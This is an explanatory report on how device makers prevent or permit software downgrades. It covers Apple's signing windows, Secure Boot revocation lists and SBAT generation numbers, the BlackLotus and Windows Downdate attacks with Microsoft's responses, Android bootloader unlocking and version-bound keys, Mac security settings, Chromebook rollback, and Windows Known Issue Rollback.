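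The grace period also weakens security. While Apple signs a version with a known hole, an attacker can get approval for it as easily as the owner can. In August 2025 Apple stopped signing iOS 18.6, a week after releasing iOS 18.6.1. By then it had also released iOS 18.6.2, which Hall's *Apple stops signing iOS 18.6, blocking downgrade from both iOS 18.6.X updates* describes as a major security update. Yet iDownloadBlog's *Apple unsigns iOS 18.6, preventing downgrades from iOS 18.6.1 or 18.6.2* reported that Apple was still signing iOS 18.6.1, which lacked those fixes. Apple evidently accepts a few days of this risk to see whether the newest release has serious problems.

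### The patched older version that owners could not install

On the day it released iOS 27, Apple also released iOS 26.7 for people who wanted to stay on the previous generation. Letem světem Applem's *Z iOS 27 už se nedá vrátit zpět na iOS 26* (2026), a Czech report, counts more than 100 security fixes in iOS 27 and more than 80 in iOS 26.7. The fixed flaws included some in the kernel and one that let an attacker run code over Bluetooth, but none were known to have been used in attacks before the release.

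iOS 26.7 might seem the obvious choice for an owner who regretted moving to iOS 27, because it had the old design and most of the new fixes. Apple offered it only as an update for phones still on iOS 26. It published no restore file for iPhones, as Levytam (2026), in *Apple Stops Signing iOS 26.6.2, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 27*, reported, and an owner on iOS 27 would have needed that file to go back.

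Apple had done the same a year earlier with iOS 18.7. Its server was still approving that version after the signing window for iOS 18.6.2 had closed, but Mendes quotes Aaron Perris, who tracks these changes, as saying there were no restore files for phones that could run iOS 26. An owner therefore needs Apple to provide the file as well as permission to install it, and the signing window covers only the permission.

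The security case for this refusal is weaker than the case for withdrawing iOS 26.6.2, because Apple considered iOS 26.7 safe enough to give to people who had never left iOS 26. The two totals don't show whether the remaining 20 or so flaws existed in iOS 26.7. Apple may also have had reasons other than security, such as the work of supporting both upgrades and downgrades between generations.

### Stopping a bad update

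A server can also refuse a version that is too new. On 26 January 2026, Apple released iOS 18.7.4, 16.7.13, 15.8.6 and 12.5.8 for older iPhones to keep core services working and fix a problem with emergency calls. Without a replacement for an expiring certificate, iMessage and FaceTime would have stopped working on some of these phones after January 2027.

Two days later Apple stopped signing all four, according to MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing Newly Released iOS Updates for Older iPhones* (2026). The updates could still appear in a phone's settings, but the phone could not install them. Apple gave no explanation. Telstra, an Australian telephone company, said it was investigating why some older Apple devices could not connect to its network, even to call the emergency number, and advised their owners to delay updating. By 12:40 that afternoon Apple was signing three of the four again.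 It kept iOS 16.7.13 blocked, which suggests the fault was in that release alone.

Apple stopped the faulty version from reaching more phones without having to send anything to them. A counter could not have done this, because it only blocks software numbered below the stored value.

The block did affect at least one owner. In a comment on the MacRumors report, someone with an iPhone X described going back to iOS 16.7.12 after hearing about the problem. The phone had backed itself up the night before, while running iOS 16.7.13, so the backup required a version that Apple would not let the phone install.

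### A day without repairs

Apple seems to have made the opposite mistake that July, when it stopped signing software it should have kept signing. Mendes (2026), in *Apple stops signing iOS versions for several older iPhones and iPads*, reported on 8 July that owners of several very old devices, including the iPhone 4S, the iPhone 5c and the first iPad mini, could no longer reinstall their software.

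MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Ability to Restore iPhone 5c, iPad Mini, and More* (2026) traced the problem to the baseband, the firmware that runs the cellular modem. Apple was still signing the iOS versions but not the accompanying modem firmware, and a cellular device needs both to be signed. iPads without a modem were unaffected.

Devices already running kept working normally. But most of the affected versions were the latest their devices could run, so owners whose software failed had no newer version to install either. The next day, MacRumors reported that signing had returned for the iPhone 5c at noon and for every other device 24 minutes later. 9to5Mac confirmed that afternoon, in *Apple stops signing iOS versions for several older iPhones and iPads*, that owners could restore the affected devices again.

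The quick reversal suggests that the closure was an error, although some MacRumors readers had taken it as proof that Apple meant to decide how long their devices would last. They were right that their devices depended on Apple. For about a day, a software fault that an owner could normally have repaired at home would have left the device unusable.

The episode also showed that Apple can keep signing an old version for years. Apple had kept iOS 8.4.1 available for some of these devices because they had to install it before upgrading to iOS 9, and owners could use the same approval to downgrade. Apple had evidently decided that keeping it available was more useful than closing every old security hole on hardware that few people still used.

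### A server compared with a counter

Apple's method handles the IETF's case of a device that has long been offline better than a counter does. A counter accepts the outdated version 2 because its version number is higher than the stored one. Apple's server refuses to sign version 2 once its signing window has closed, even if version 3 has never reached the device. With a counter, the maker has to get a new release onto each device before that device will refuse any more old versions.

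The server can also treat each version separately. In the door lock example, Apple could withdraw the flawed version 1.2 and leave the harmless 1.3 available, which a counter cannot do. Withdrawing a version this way doesn't use up fuses, so Apple can withdraw any number of versions, and it can correct a mistake in a way that OnePlus could not.

A counter benefits the owner because its rule stays fixed until she installs another update. If two releases have the same security level and she has kept the files, she can move between them offline and without anyone's permission, even if the maker has since gone out of business. An iPhone owner has no such assurance for any version, including the one her phone is running now. If Apple's server disappeared, her phone would still start, but nobody could reinstall its software.

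Apple could give owners much more freedom to downgrade without changing the phones. It would only need to change a setting on its server to keep approving an older release for a month instead of a week, or to approve the last release of each generation permanently. The short window on iPhones is therefore a policy that Apple renews with every release, whereas a blown fuse would prevent Apple as well as its customers from going back to older releases.

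## Lists of banned boot software on Windows and Linux PCs

Apple makes all the system software that an iPhone starts, so it can decide which old versions the phone rejects. No single company does this for PCs, which may run Windows, Linux or both, and may have plug-in cards with their own start-up code. The makers of this software number their releases separately, so a single counter wouldn't work. Version 5 of one company's boot program may have a security hole that version 2 of another's never had. The PC therefore has to block outdated boot programs by name, or by a number attached to each name.

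### The revocation list and its 32 kilobytes

A PC's firmware, the code on the motherboard that runs first, follows a standard called UEFI, which includes a signature check called Secure Boot. According to Debian's *SBAT.md*, a design document for Linux boot software, most PCs trust two signing authorities, both run by Microsoft, one for Windows and one for everyone else's boot programs. heise online's *Attack bypasses BitLocker using Windows Recovery Environment* points out that Secure Boot checks the certificate behind a signature but not the program's version.

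The firmware therefore keeps a second list, known as DBX, of validly signed software that it must refuse anyway. An entry in this revocation list can be the hash of one file, which blocks only that file, or a signing certificate, which blocks everything signed with it. Blocking a certificate is usually far too broad, since even the narrower certificates under Microsoft's certificate authority for third-party software each cover about a year's worth of boot programs and drivers.

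Linux makes the list grow quickly. Most Linux distributions use shim, a small program signed by Microsoft that contains the distribution's own key. Shim uses this key to check the next program, usually GRUB, which loads the Linux kernel. Many distributions sign their own copies of GRUB, in many versions, and each copy has a different hash.

In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in the GRUB boot loader. Blocking the vulnerable copies took 150 hashes and three certificates, which filled about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a PC typically has for its list of banned boot software. With earlier entries, the list could reach almost 15 kilobytes, leaving room for only one more event of that size. According to an estimate in a comment in *sbat.h*, a file in the open-source network boot program iPXE, the list can only ever hold entries for a single-digit number of such events.

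### Generation numbers

Shim's developers worked with Microsoft on a more compact method, Secure Boot Advanced Targeting, or SBAT. Each boot program carries the names of its components with a generation number for each, and the signature covers them. The PC stores a minimum generation for some of these names. Shim starts a program only if

generation(name) ≥ stored minimum(name) for every name that has a stored minimum.

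When GRUB's developers fix a serious flaw, they raise GRUB's generation number, for example from 3 to 4. Changing one stored digit then blocks every vendor's older versions of GRUB, however many there are, without taking up extra space.

A maker can also have its own number for mistakes that only it made. In the design document's example, a fictional Vendor C gets its copy of a GRUB fix wrong and has to correct it.

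| Event | Numbers in Vendor C's newest GRUB | Minimum stored on the PC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flaw | GRUB 3, Vendor C 1 | GRUB 3 |
| All makers fix a flaw in GRUB | GRUB 4, Vendor C 1 | GRUB 4 |
| Vendor C corrects its own bad fix | GRUB 4, Vendor C 2 | GRUB 4, Vendor C 2 |
| All makers fix another flaw | GRUB 5, Vendor C 2 | GRUB 5 |

In the third row, other makers' copies at GRUB 4 still start, so those makers don't have to publish anything. In the last row, the PC can drop its entry for Vendor C, because the bad copy is at GRUB 4 and fails anyway.

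This is close to the security counter that Ban proposed for small devices, but with a separate counter for each name. jsetje (2023), in *SBAT security generations for the Linux kernel*, explains that the numbers show that particular flaws have been fixed in a program, not how secure the program is. For Secure Boot, they cover only flaws that could let untrusted code run with high privileges.

An attacker might try to roll back the stored minimums instead of the boot program, using an older list that also has a valid signature. The firmware prevents this by accepting a new list only if its signed timestamp is later than the current list's.

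The document has a stricter rule for software that is no longer supported. It recommends setting the product's minimum above any number the product ever carried, so that no version of it starts under Secure Boot. The reason given is that nobody looks for security holes in abandoned software any more. But an owner who depends on such a system would lose it even if nobody had found a hole in it.

SBAT also fails to block shims that predate it, because shim does the comparison and those versions lack the check. In February 2026 the security company ESET reported a set of old, defective shims that PCs still accepted, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June. According to Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026), there were 11 of them, at least one from 2013, and even novices could carry out the attack. The article blames Microsoft for not revoking the files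 once their flaws were known. Generation numbers slow the growth of the revocation list, but the firmware still needs the list for programs too old to check themselves.

### BlackLotus

BlackLotus was a bootkit, malicious software that loads before the operating system. It circulated on hacker forums from October 2022, according to TecnoAndroid's *BlackX, il bootkit UEFI che aggira Secure Boot con Baton Drop*, and in March 2023 ESET confirmed that it worked even on fully updated Windows 11 PCs.

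It used a flaw called Baton Drop in the Windows boot manager, the program that the firmware starts to load Windows. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in 2022, but UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows*, citing Ars Technica, reports that the company had not revoked the certificate used to sign the old boot managers. An attacker could therefore put a genuine old boot manager back on an updated PC, and the firmware would accept it.

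Microsoft could not simply ban the certificate. It dates from 2011 and had signed every earlier Windows boot manager, so a PC that banned it too soon would refuse its own Windows. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) records the slow response:

- On 9 May 2023 the company released first protections that administrators had to turn on by hand, and in July it simplified the steps.
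- In April 2024 it gave up trying to list every vulnerable boot manager and offered a ban on the 2011 certificate instead.
- In July 2024 it added a version check and asked customers to start deploying the whole package.
- It has yet to set a date for the last phase, in which Windows updates will impose the ban on every PC that can take it.

The package has four parts. It first adds a new certificate from 2023 to those the firmware trusts, then installs a boot manager signed with it. It adds the 2011 certificate to the revocation list only after that. Microsoft linked the parts so that nobody can apply them in the wrong order.

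The fourth part is a Secure Version Number, Microsoft's counterpart to an SBAT generation. The new boot manager contains this number and stops if it is lower than the minimum stored in the firmware. Microsoft plans to raise both the number and the minimum whenever it fixes a significant security flaw in the boot manager. Older boot managers, like the old shims, don't check their own version, so the number protects a PC only after the certificate ban has blocked those boot managers.

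### Windows Downdate

BlackLotus replaced one program at the start of the boot chain. Alon Leviev, a researcher at SafeBreach Labs, wondered whether an attacker could use Windows Update to roll back the rest. He presented a tool that does this, Windows Downdate, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

According to SecurityWeek's *Windows Update Flaws Allow Undetectable Downgrade Attacks*, Leviev took control of the update process and made it install older versions of essential Windows components, including parts of the virtualization software that isolates some of the system's secrets from Windows itself. The PC then reported that it was fully up to date, although thousands of previously fixed vulnerabilities had returned.

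The older files were Microsoft's own, but Windows did not properly verify the list of replacements that the updater carries out. With a manipulated list, the updater skipped its integrity checks and the rule that reserves system files for Windows' own installer. Leviev also got around a lock stored in the firmware that should have kept the isolation switched on. Windows had no general rule that a system file must be recent, so the rolled-back files loaded normally.

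SafeBreach had told Microsoft in February, but no fix was ready when Leviev spoke. Microsoft published two advisories alongside the talk. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) covers one of them, CVE-2024-21302, which an attacker needs administrator privileges to exploit. Microsoft blocks outdated versions through signed policies because there were too many old files to ban one by one.

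One policy, now on by default, stops Windows from loading outdated files behind the isolation feature while the system is running. It covered Windows 10 22H2 and later by April 2025, and all supported releases from the first Windows 10 onward by that July. With this policy, an owner can still uninstall an update and start the PC. A stricter, optional policy has a lock in the firmware, and the PC does not start if someone removes that policy or replaces it with an older one.

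Some newer systems, including Windows 11 24H2, also tie encryption keys to the default policy. A grace period lets the owner go back by one update package and keep access to the protected data, but only if nobody has applied the stricter policy. Microsoft's guidance covers only the files behind the isolation feature, and Leviev could replace more than those.

### Whether an administrator needs a downgrade

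Both attacks require existing access to the PC. BlackLotus needs administrator rights or physical access, and Microsoft notes that attackers commonly use the flaw to keep control of a device they can already access. An administrator can already install programs, read other users' files and turn off many protections, which raises the question of what an attacker with those rights gains from an old boot manager.

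The answer depends on which protections are supposed to hold against an administrator. Virtualization-based security, the isolation feature that Leviev attacked, is one, because it keeps certain secrets from Windows and so from anyone who controls Windows. Microsoft warns that a rollback could let an administrator extract this data. Secure Boot is another, since administrator rights are not meant to let anyone run unsigned code before Windows starts. A bootkit that gets past Secure Boot can turn off antivirus software, and UA.News reports that it can survive a reinstallation of Windows if the infected boot partition is left unchanged.

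The objection does not hold for disk encryption, because a thief with a stolen laptop has no administrator rights. In May 2026, heise online described such a case, in which an outdated boot manager helped an attacker get past BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows. The risk is mainly to PCs that unlock the disk without a PIN.

Some attackers have installed a bootkit even though they already had administrator rights. In October 2026 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a new bootkit, BlackX, in *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026). Its targets were diplomatic bodies in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, and Kaspersky attributed it, with medium confidence, to the Chinese-speaking group APT41. The intruders first entered the networks and gained administrator rights, then used BlackX to hide, keep their access, and load a driver meant to disable security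 software.

Accounts of the outcome differ. CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» обнаружила кибератаки на диппредставительства в Центральной Азии* (2026), a Russian report based on the company's statement, says Kaspersky's product blocked an attempt to disable it, which stopped the attack. TecnoAndroid and UA.News report that machines were infected. Both accounts can be true if the bootkit got past Secure Boot and failed at the next stage, the sequence CNews describes.

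TecnoAndroid adds that every victim was running a fully updated version of Windows. Their administrators had not manually banned the 2011 certificate, so attackers could still exploit a flaw in 2026 that Microsoft had fixed in 2022. Kaspersky's researcher, quoted by UA.News, thought this was common because administrators rarely do anything more once an update has installed, and the instructions are deep in Microsoft's website.

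### What a ban can break

Administrators who found the instructions had reasons to hesitate. Microsoft warns that nobody can reverse the ban on a PC that continues to use Secure Boot. Reformatting the disk doesn't remove the ban, because the list is in the firmware.

Recovery drives cause the most trouble. A USB stick made before the ban contains an old boot manager that the PC no longer runs, and the owner is likely to discover this only after Windows has failed. Each later increase in the Secure Version Number makes existing sticks useless again. Some firmware also can't store the new entries correctly. Microsoft withheld the changes from certain HP machines and many Arm-based PCs, and warned that some VMware virtual machines would not start after the changes. It advised companies to test one device of each type before updating the rest.

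The strict policy against Windows Downdate affects owners more directly. Windows users normally undo a bad change by uninstalling an update or using a restore point. On a PC with the firmware lock, if either step returns Windows to a state from before the policy, the PC will not start. Microsoft warns that the PC will show no error message and may restart repeatedly.

A PC owner can undo these bans, unlike the owner of a phone with a blown fuse. She can turn off Secure Boot in the firmware menu and remove the policy, or reset the Secure Boot keys to clear the certificate ban. But turning off Secure Boot disables the check on all boot software, even if she only wants to run one old version.

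In August 2024, a Windows update raised the stored SBAT minimum, and some PCs with both Windows and Linux could no longer start Linux. Because the minimum is stored for the PC as a whole, shim then refused Linux boot programs with lower generations, even though the owners had not changed or downgraded anything in Linux. *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions* (Burmashev, 2024), an Oracle developer's slides for a Linux conference, mentions such dual-boot failures among the reasons to discuss SBAT.

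A reviewer in *SBAT feedback*, a 2021 mailing-list discussion of the design, had predicted that rising minimums would break some users' systems. The reviewer asked for a half-way setting for people who wanted some of Secure Boot's benefits but whose software didn't meet the current requirements. Another participant agreed that Secure Boot was too "all or nothing" and suggested letting people start older signed software after a coloured warning. This would have kept the dual-boot PCs working, but it would do little against a bootkit on an unattended server unless the machine also waited for someone to press a key.

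### Enforcement in late 2026

Microsoft has not yet made the ban on the 2011 certificate compulsory. It promised not to start the compulsory phase before January 2026 and to give at least six months' notice. As of 10 June 2026, when it last recorded a change to its guidance, it had announced no date. Even if Microsoft had given notice at the end of October 2026, the phase could not begin before the end of April 2027. Once it begins, Windows updates will automatically add the certificate to the revocation list, and administrators will not be able to opt out.

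Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* reports that the certificate expired on 19 October, but a certificate's expiry does not block any boot software. The matching certificate for non-Windows software expired in June, and ESET warned that old boot programs signed with an expired certificate still pass Secure Boot until someone explicitly revokes them (The Hacker News, 2026).

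Certificate expiry does affect future bans. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that PCs without the 2023 certificates will start normally and receive ordinary Windows updates, but will get no new revocation lists or boot manager fixes. If researchers find another dangerous old boot program, those PCs will keep accepting it. Most supported PCs should receive the new certificates automatically, but Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* (2026) reported that the rollout was still under way in September and that Microsoft had not published how many PCs were waiting.

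## Running old software without access to protected data

A PC owner who turns off Secure Boot to run one old boot program turns off the check on all boot software. Android phones, and to some extent Macs and Chromebooks, instead let the owner run old software, or software of her own choosing, but block it from reading the data that the newer software protected. The device then has less need to verify the requester's identity, because a thief who makes the same request gets a working system with no readable data. A personal AI agent could similarly run in a restricted form after a rollback.

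How good such a compromise is depends on whether it stops a thief who has the device, whether it stops a remote intruder, and what the owner has to give up.

### Unlocking an Android phone

A locked Android phone refuses to start software that fails its checks, while an unlocked one starts it anyway. The Android Open Source Project's *Lock and unlock the bootloader* and the Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* describe how an owner should be able to move from one state to the other:

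1. She gets past the lock screen, opens the developer options and turns on a switch called "OEM unlocking". Until she does, the bootloader rejects any request to unlock.
2. She restarts the phone into its bootloader and sends the unlock command from a computer.
3. The phone shows a warning with "Do not unlock" already selected. She has to change the selection with the volume keys and confirm it with the power button. If she presses nothing for 30 seconds, the command fails.
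4. The bootloader erases her data and clears the working memory, where secrets from the last session might remain. It also sets the stored rollback indexes to zero.
5. Only after the erasure does the bootloader record that the phone is unlocked.

If the phone did step 5 before step 4, a thief could cut the power in between and restart an unlocked phone with all its data intact.

Google's compatibility rules, in the Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity*, require the physical confirmation. But they don't give every owner the right to unlock, because makers can build phones that don't support unlocking.

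Each time an unlocked phone starts, it shows a ten-second warning not to store sensitive data on it. The warning is more useful to a second-hand buyer, or to someone whose phone someone else had for an hour, than to the person who unlocked it, who already knows this.

An owner can remove the warning by installing last year's official release on the unlocked phone and then locking it again. Locking erases the data and zeroes the indexes a second time, so the minimum accepted version rises only to that of the old release. The result is an ordinary locked phone running version 2. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*, the buyer of a used phone can lock it to be confident that it is in a state the manufacturer produced. The old release also meets that description, so a phone that shows no warning may still be running old software.

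Unlocking can't reset fuses, so an unlocked OnePlus 13 still refuses the older bootloader. Copperhead, which made a hardened version of Android, explains in *Verified boot / remote hardware attestation* that some makers instead store the minimum versions of later-stage firmware in replay-protected memory, so that owners can unlock a phone and downgrade that firmware.

### What a thief and an intruder gain

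A thief who can't get past the lock screen can't turn on the OEM unlocking switch. If the owner left it on, and the setting survives a factory reset, the thief can unlock the bootloader, but the owner's data will be erased. The thief may still be able to use or sell the hardware, since erasure protects only the data.

Android has a second barrier in case the erasure fails. Apps can keep encryption keys in a protected part of the phone that Android itself can't read. The Android Open Source Project (2017) requires this key store to tie every key to the phone's lock state and to the public key that verified its system. If either changes, the existing keys stop working until someone restores the earlier state. An attacker's system might therefore be unable to open encrypted files left on the phone.

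A remote intruder with full control of Android might be able to turn on the switch, but can't press the buttons. Completing the process would also destroy the data the intruder wanted.

An attacker has a much better chance if the owner has already left the phone's bootloader unlocked, because he can then alter the system itself. According to Copperhead, a factory reset should remove an attacker's code from a locked phone, since it can hide only among the user's files. Unlocking the bootloader erased the photos already on the phone, which protected them from the attacker, but any photos the owner has taken since don't have that protection.

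### What the owner pays

An owner can reduce the loss by copying her files to a computer before installing the old software. But once she copies them back, the old software can read them, and so can anyone who exploits its security holes.

A user can't back up keys that never leave the phone's hardware. An app that relied on such a key to prove her identity has to register her again.

According to the unlock warning, a different system can cause installed apps to "stop working properly". An app can also deliberately refuse to run, using a technique Copperhead describes called remote attestation. The app asks the key store to create a new key, and the protected hardware signs a certificate for it that records how the phone started, which Android version it runs and how recent its security fixes are. The app's server then checks the signature. Malware that controls Android can't forge this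 certificate, though it could still attack the protected hardware.

Copperhead built an app on this technique to help owners detect tampering, but banks can also use it to turn customers away. Many banking apps refuse unlocked phones, and so does Google's own contactless payment service. This is reasonable from the bank's side, because it can't tell an owner who likes an older interface from an intruder who has replaced the system. But an owner who unlocks her phone may no longer be able to use it as a wallet, even if she has kept all her files.

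### A phone locked with the owner's own key

On the Pixel 2 and later Pixel phones, an owner can run her own software without giving up signature checks. She creates a key pair, signs her chosen system with the private key, unlocks the phone and stores the public key on it. After she locks the phone again, it starts systems signed with either Google's key or hers. According to the Android Open Source Project, everything else works as on any locked phone, including rollback protection.

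Only the end user, not the factory or a shop, may install such a key. Setting or removing it should require physical confirmation, and the phone must keep it in tamper-evident storage. At each start, the phone shows a ten-second notice with the first eight digits of the key's hash, so an owner who knows her digits can tell if someone has substituted another key.

When an owner signs her phone's software with her own key, installing a release with a higher rollback index still raises the minimum version the phone accepts, but she chooses the index. If the phone has stored 5 and she wants to return to an older system with index 4, she can re-sign that system with index 5, and the phone will accept it. A thief with the original copy can't do this because he doesn't have her secret key. Brown suggested the same workaround for manufacturers.

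The phone will start a system she has signed even if it has known security holes. If she never raises the rollback index from zero, anyone who gets one of her old images can reinstall it. She also has to keep her signing key secret, because anyone who steals it can sign malware that the phone will start.

Few people build their own version of Android. Someone who installs a system like Copperhead's would normally install that project's key, which lets the project, instead of Google, choose the minimum version. They can stop using the project's system later, but doing so erases the phone again. Payment apps may still refuse to work, because the phone reports that it started with a key installed by its user.

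### Keys that older software cannot use

Erasure doesn't protect data if an attacker can roll back a phone without unlocking it, for instance because the maker has never raised the rollback index. Android covers this case with version-bound keys. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Version binding*, the key store records the system version and patch level with each key. The patch level is the year and month of the last security fixes, so March 2016 is 201603.

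The recommended design doesn't simply compare a label. The phone stores each key in encrypted form and derives the key that decrypts it from several inputs:

wrapping key = derive(chip's secret, boot key and lock state, system version, patch levels).

If an attacker changes the patch level recorded in the stored file, the phone derives a different wrapping key and can't recover the original. The attacker also can't make old software report a newer level, as long as the start-up checks work, because the bootloader reads the level from the signed part of the system image and passes it to the key store before Android starts.

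Suppose a messaging app creates a key while the phone is at patch level 9, and an attacker then gets the phone to start a genuine system at level 7.

- The level 7 system asks to use the key. The levels differ, so the key store refuses and replies that the key needs an upgrade.
- The system asks for the upgrade. The key store refuses that as well, because the key's level is higher than the system's.
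- The messages stay encrypted. If the phone returns to level 9, the key works again.

If the phone instead moves forward to level 10, the first request fails in the same way but the upgrade succeeds. The key store returns a new copy of the key marked 10, and software at level 9 can't use that copy.

This arrangement has a small gap, because the old copy marked 9 remains valid after the upgrade and a phone that returned to level 9 could still use it. Android usually deletes the old copy shortly afterwards. According to the documentation, there is also a narrow opening early in start-up, when the system reports its own version to the key store, though the other boot checks should make it hard to exploit.

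Since Android 9, the system, the hardware drivers and the boot image can each have their own patch level. The key store checks each level separately, so an attacker who rolls back only the drivers still loses access to the keys.

As Copperhead notes, this protects the keys even when a new release has the same rollback index as the old one. It also makes equal indexes much less useful to an owner who wants to roll back. Her phone may start last month's release, but that release can't open her files, because Android protects its storage encryption with keys of this kind. She usually has to erase the phone, just as if she had unlocked it.

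Intel's Software Guard Extensions, or SGX, handles old keys differently. SGX is a processor feature, now found mainly in servers, that runs a program in an isolated area of memory called an enclave. The developer signs the enclave with a security version number, and the processor derives encryption keys for it from a secret in the chip, the developer's identity and a version number that the enclave requests. It supplies the key only if

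requested version ≤ enclave's own version.

SGX has a key for every enclave version, and an enclave can derive the keys for earlier versions but not later ones. An enclave at version 9 can therefore get the version 7 key and read the data that version 7 stored. Android instead moves a single key forward and discards the old copy.

The SGX method allows more flexibility for rollback. Both enclaves can read data encrypted with the version 7 key until the newer one re-encrypts it at version 9. A developer could move passwords to version 9 but leave harmless preferences at version 7 so that they survive a rollback. However, data that has not been re-encrypted remains exposed to an attacker who runs the old enclave.

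### The Mac's security settings

A Mac with an Apple processor has a separate security setting for each copy of macOS installed on it, so an owner can keep an old version for one stubborn program next to a current version for everything else. Apple offers three settings:

- Full Security, the default, needs the same server approval as an iPhone. It accepts only software that was the latest available at installation, according to Apple's *Startup security in macOS*.
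- Reduced Security accepts Apple's general signature, which never expires, so it doesn't itself protect against rollback.
- Permissive Security also accepts a kernel that the owner has built herself.

To lower a Mac's security setting, the user holds down the power button to start the recovery system, which malware can't do, and proves that she is authorised. According to Apple's documentation, older versions of macOS need Reduced Security. The Eclectic Light Company's *Mastering Secure Boot on Apple silicon* (2024) reports that they didn't appear to need it at the time. Apple's server may still have been signing the older versions for individual Macs.

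Unlike an Android owner, a Mac owner keeps her files when she lowers the security setting. Apple's *Sealed Key Protection (SKP)* describes how this works. At start-up, the hardware measures the system software and the security setting, and derives a key from the results. That key decrypts a second key, which is needed to access the user's data. If an attacker changes the software or the setting, the hardware derives the wrong key and the data stays inaccessible. Before an authorised change, the Mac works out what the new measurements will be and encrypts the second key to match them, so the data is still accessible after the restart.

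A thief without the owner's password can't authorise the change. He can erase and restore the Mac from another computer, but this makes the old data permanently inaccessible. A remote intruder can't make the change either, because it requires holding down the power button. But once the owner is running an old version, the intruder can exploit its published vulnerabilities while her files are unlocked, so Reduced Security passes the second test only until she uses it to run old software.

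Permissive Security is closer to Android's compromise. When a Mac loads an untrusted kernel, some decryption keys become unavailable, so the kernel can't read a trusted system's data. The Eclectic Light Company reports that this normally disables Apple Pay. Apple requires the highest start-up setting for Apple Pay only on older Macs with its T2 security chip, which suggests that Reduced Security alone doesn't disable it on newer ones.

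### Rollback on Chromebooks

On a Chromebook that belongs to a school or company, the organisation, not the user, decides whether to roll back ChromeOS. Google's *Roll back ChromeOS to a previous version* tells administrators to choose a target version in a web console and turn on rollback, for all devices or for one group. In practice, rollback is limited to the three most recent versions. According to Google, a laptop newly added to a group with an older target won't roll back to it.

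Rollback erases the laptop. Users usually lose less than they would on a phone, since ChromeOS keeps most work in their online accounts, but files stored only on the laptop are gone.

The owner of a Chromebook that no organisation manages can go back one version of ChromeOS. According to Dell's *How to Revert ChromeOS Back to a Previous Installed Version*, the owner presses a key combination twice on the login screen and chooses "Powerwash and Revert" ("Powerwash" is Google's name for a factory reset).

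This option erases the laptop, so a thief who uses it can't get the owner's files. In the managed version, the command to roll back arrives over the network, which creates a weakness that the phones and Macs avoid. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account could return a whole school's laptops to an earlier version without touching any of them. The erasure would protect the files stored on them, but pupils would then sign in again on software with known security holes. Those holes would be fairly recent, because a laptop can only go back a limited number of versions.

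### Erasure or proof of ownership

| Method | Stops a thief without the passcode? | Stops a remote intruder? | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked Android phone | Yes, for earlier data | Only until she unlocks it | Stored data, start-up checks, many payment apps |
| Pixel locked with her own key | Yes, if she keeps the key safe | Mostly, if she signs sound software and raises the index | Stored data, some payment apps |
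| Android's version-bound keys | Yes, through old software | Yes, after a rollback | Her own access after a rollback |
| Mac at Reduced Security | Yes | Only until she runs old software | Recent security fixes, but no files |
| Managed Chromebook | Yes | Not one with the administrator's account | Files stored only on the laptop |

Of these, only the Mac lets an owner lower the protection and keep all her data. Apple accepts a held power button and a correct password as enough proof that she is entitled to do so. Android requires similar proof, since she has to get past the lock screen and then press the buttons, but it erases the phone anyway.

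Android's data wipe makes sense when an abusive partner knows the owner's passcode, because he can't secretly replace the system and return the phone with her messages still on it. On a Mac, someone with the administrator's password can lower the security setting without erasing the owner's files, so she may not notice. But on Android, an owner who only wants to restore the battery life she had last month also loses her data, and the older release still lacks the latest security fixes.

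## Reversing a change while keeping the security fixes

A maker that wants to give owners the old behaviour with the new fixes has to separate changes that normally ship together. Microsoft builds switches into Windows that can turn off a single faulty change. Apple delivers some urgent fixes as small patches that the owner can remove. A maker can also backport security fixes to an older version, so that people who dislike the newest version don't have to install it.

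### A switch inside Windows

Microsoft releases Windows fixes in bundled updates several times a month. According to Microsoft's documentation, a user whose PC had trouble with one fix used to have three choices: uninstall the whole update, skip it, or keep it and wait for a correction. Uninstalling or skipping the update left the PC without its security fixes, while keeping it left the user with the fault.

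Known Issue Rollback, which Microsoft has used since late 2019, withdraws one fix and leaves the others in place. Vernon (2021), in *Known Issue Rollback*, explains how it works. A Windows developer who corrects a bug leaves the old code where it is and adds the new code beside it. Each time Windows reaches that point, it checks a setting:

if the fix is enabled, run the new code; if not, run the old code.

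Every fix starts out enabled. If one causes a serious problem, Microsoft disables it through its update service. The PC uses the old code after its next restart, but the update stays installed.

Suppose an update contains seven ordinary bug fixes and three security fixes, and one of the seven stops some printers from working. Uninstalling the update would remove all ten. With the switch, Microsoft turns off the faulty fix and the PC keeps the other nine. The bug it was meant to correct comes back, so this only makes sense if the old bug was milder than the new one.

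Microsoft doesn't put security fixes behind a switch because, Vernon says, the method keeps the old code on the PC, and the code a security fix replaces is usually easier to exploit. Anyone who could change the setting could restore the vulnerability without installing anything. A signature check or a security counter wouldn't catch this, because the PC would still be running the newest release.

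The exclusion depends on developers knowing which of their fixes matter for security, and David Brown objected to security counters because developers often don't know this. If someone later finds a way to exploit a bug that Microsoft had classed as ordinary, the vulnerable code is still on every PC that has the switch. Most of those PCs will be running the new code and will be safe, but any on which Microsoft or an administrator has turned the fix off will be vulnerable.

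### The Microsoft Store fault of April 2020

In April 2020 Microsoft released a preview update for Windows 10 version 1903 that contained no security fixes. One of its changes to the Microsoft Store was faulty. People who had bought add-ons for PC games before the update found that Windows no longer treated them as licensed, and the games wouldn't run. Vernon gives the sequence in Pacific time:

| Time | What happened | PCs |
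|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Staff who monitor social media noticed about a dozen similar complaints | Just over 110,000 had installed the update |
| 29 April | Engineers found the faulty change | 170,000 had installed the update |
| 29 April, 7:40 pm | Microsoft decided to turn the change off | |
| 29 April, 10:00 pm | Microsoft began sending out the new setting | |
| 30 April, 6:00 pm | | 145 million had the new setting |
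| 3 May | | 236 million had the new setting |

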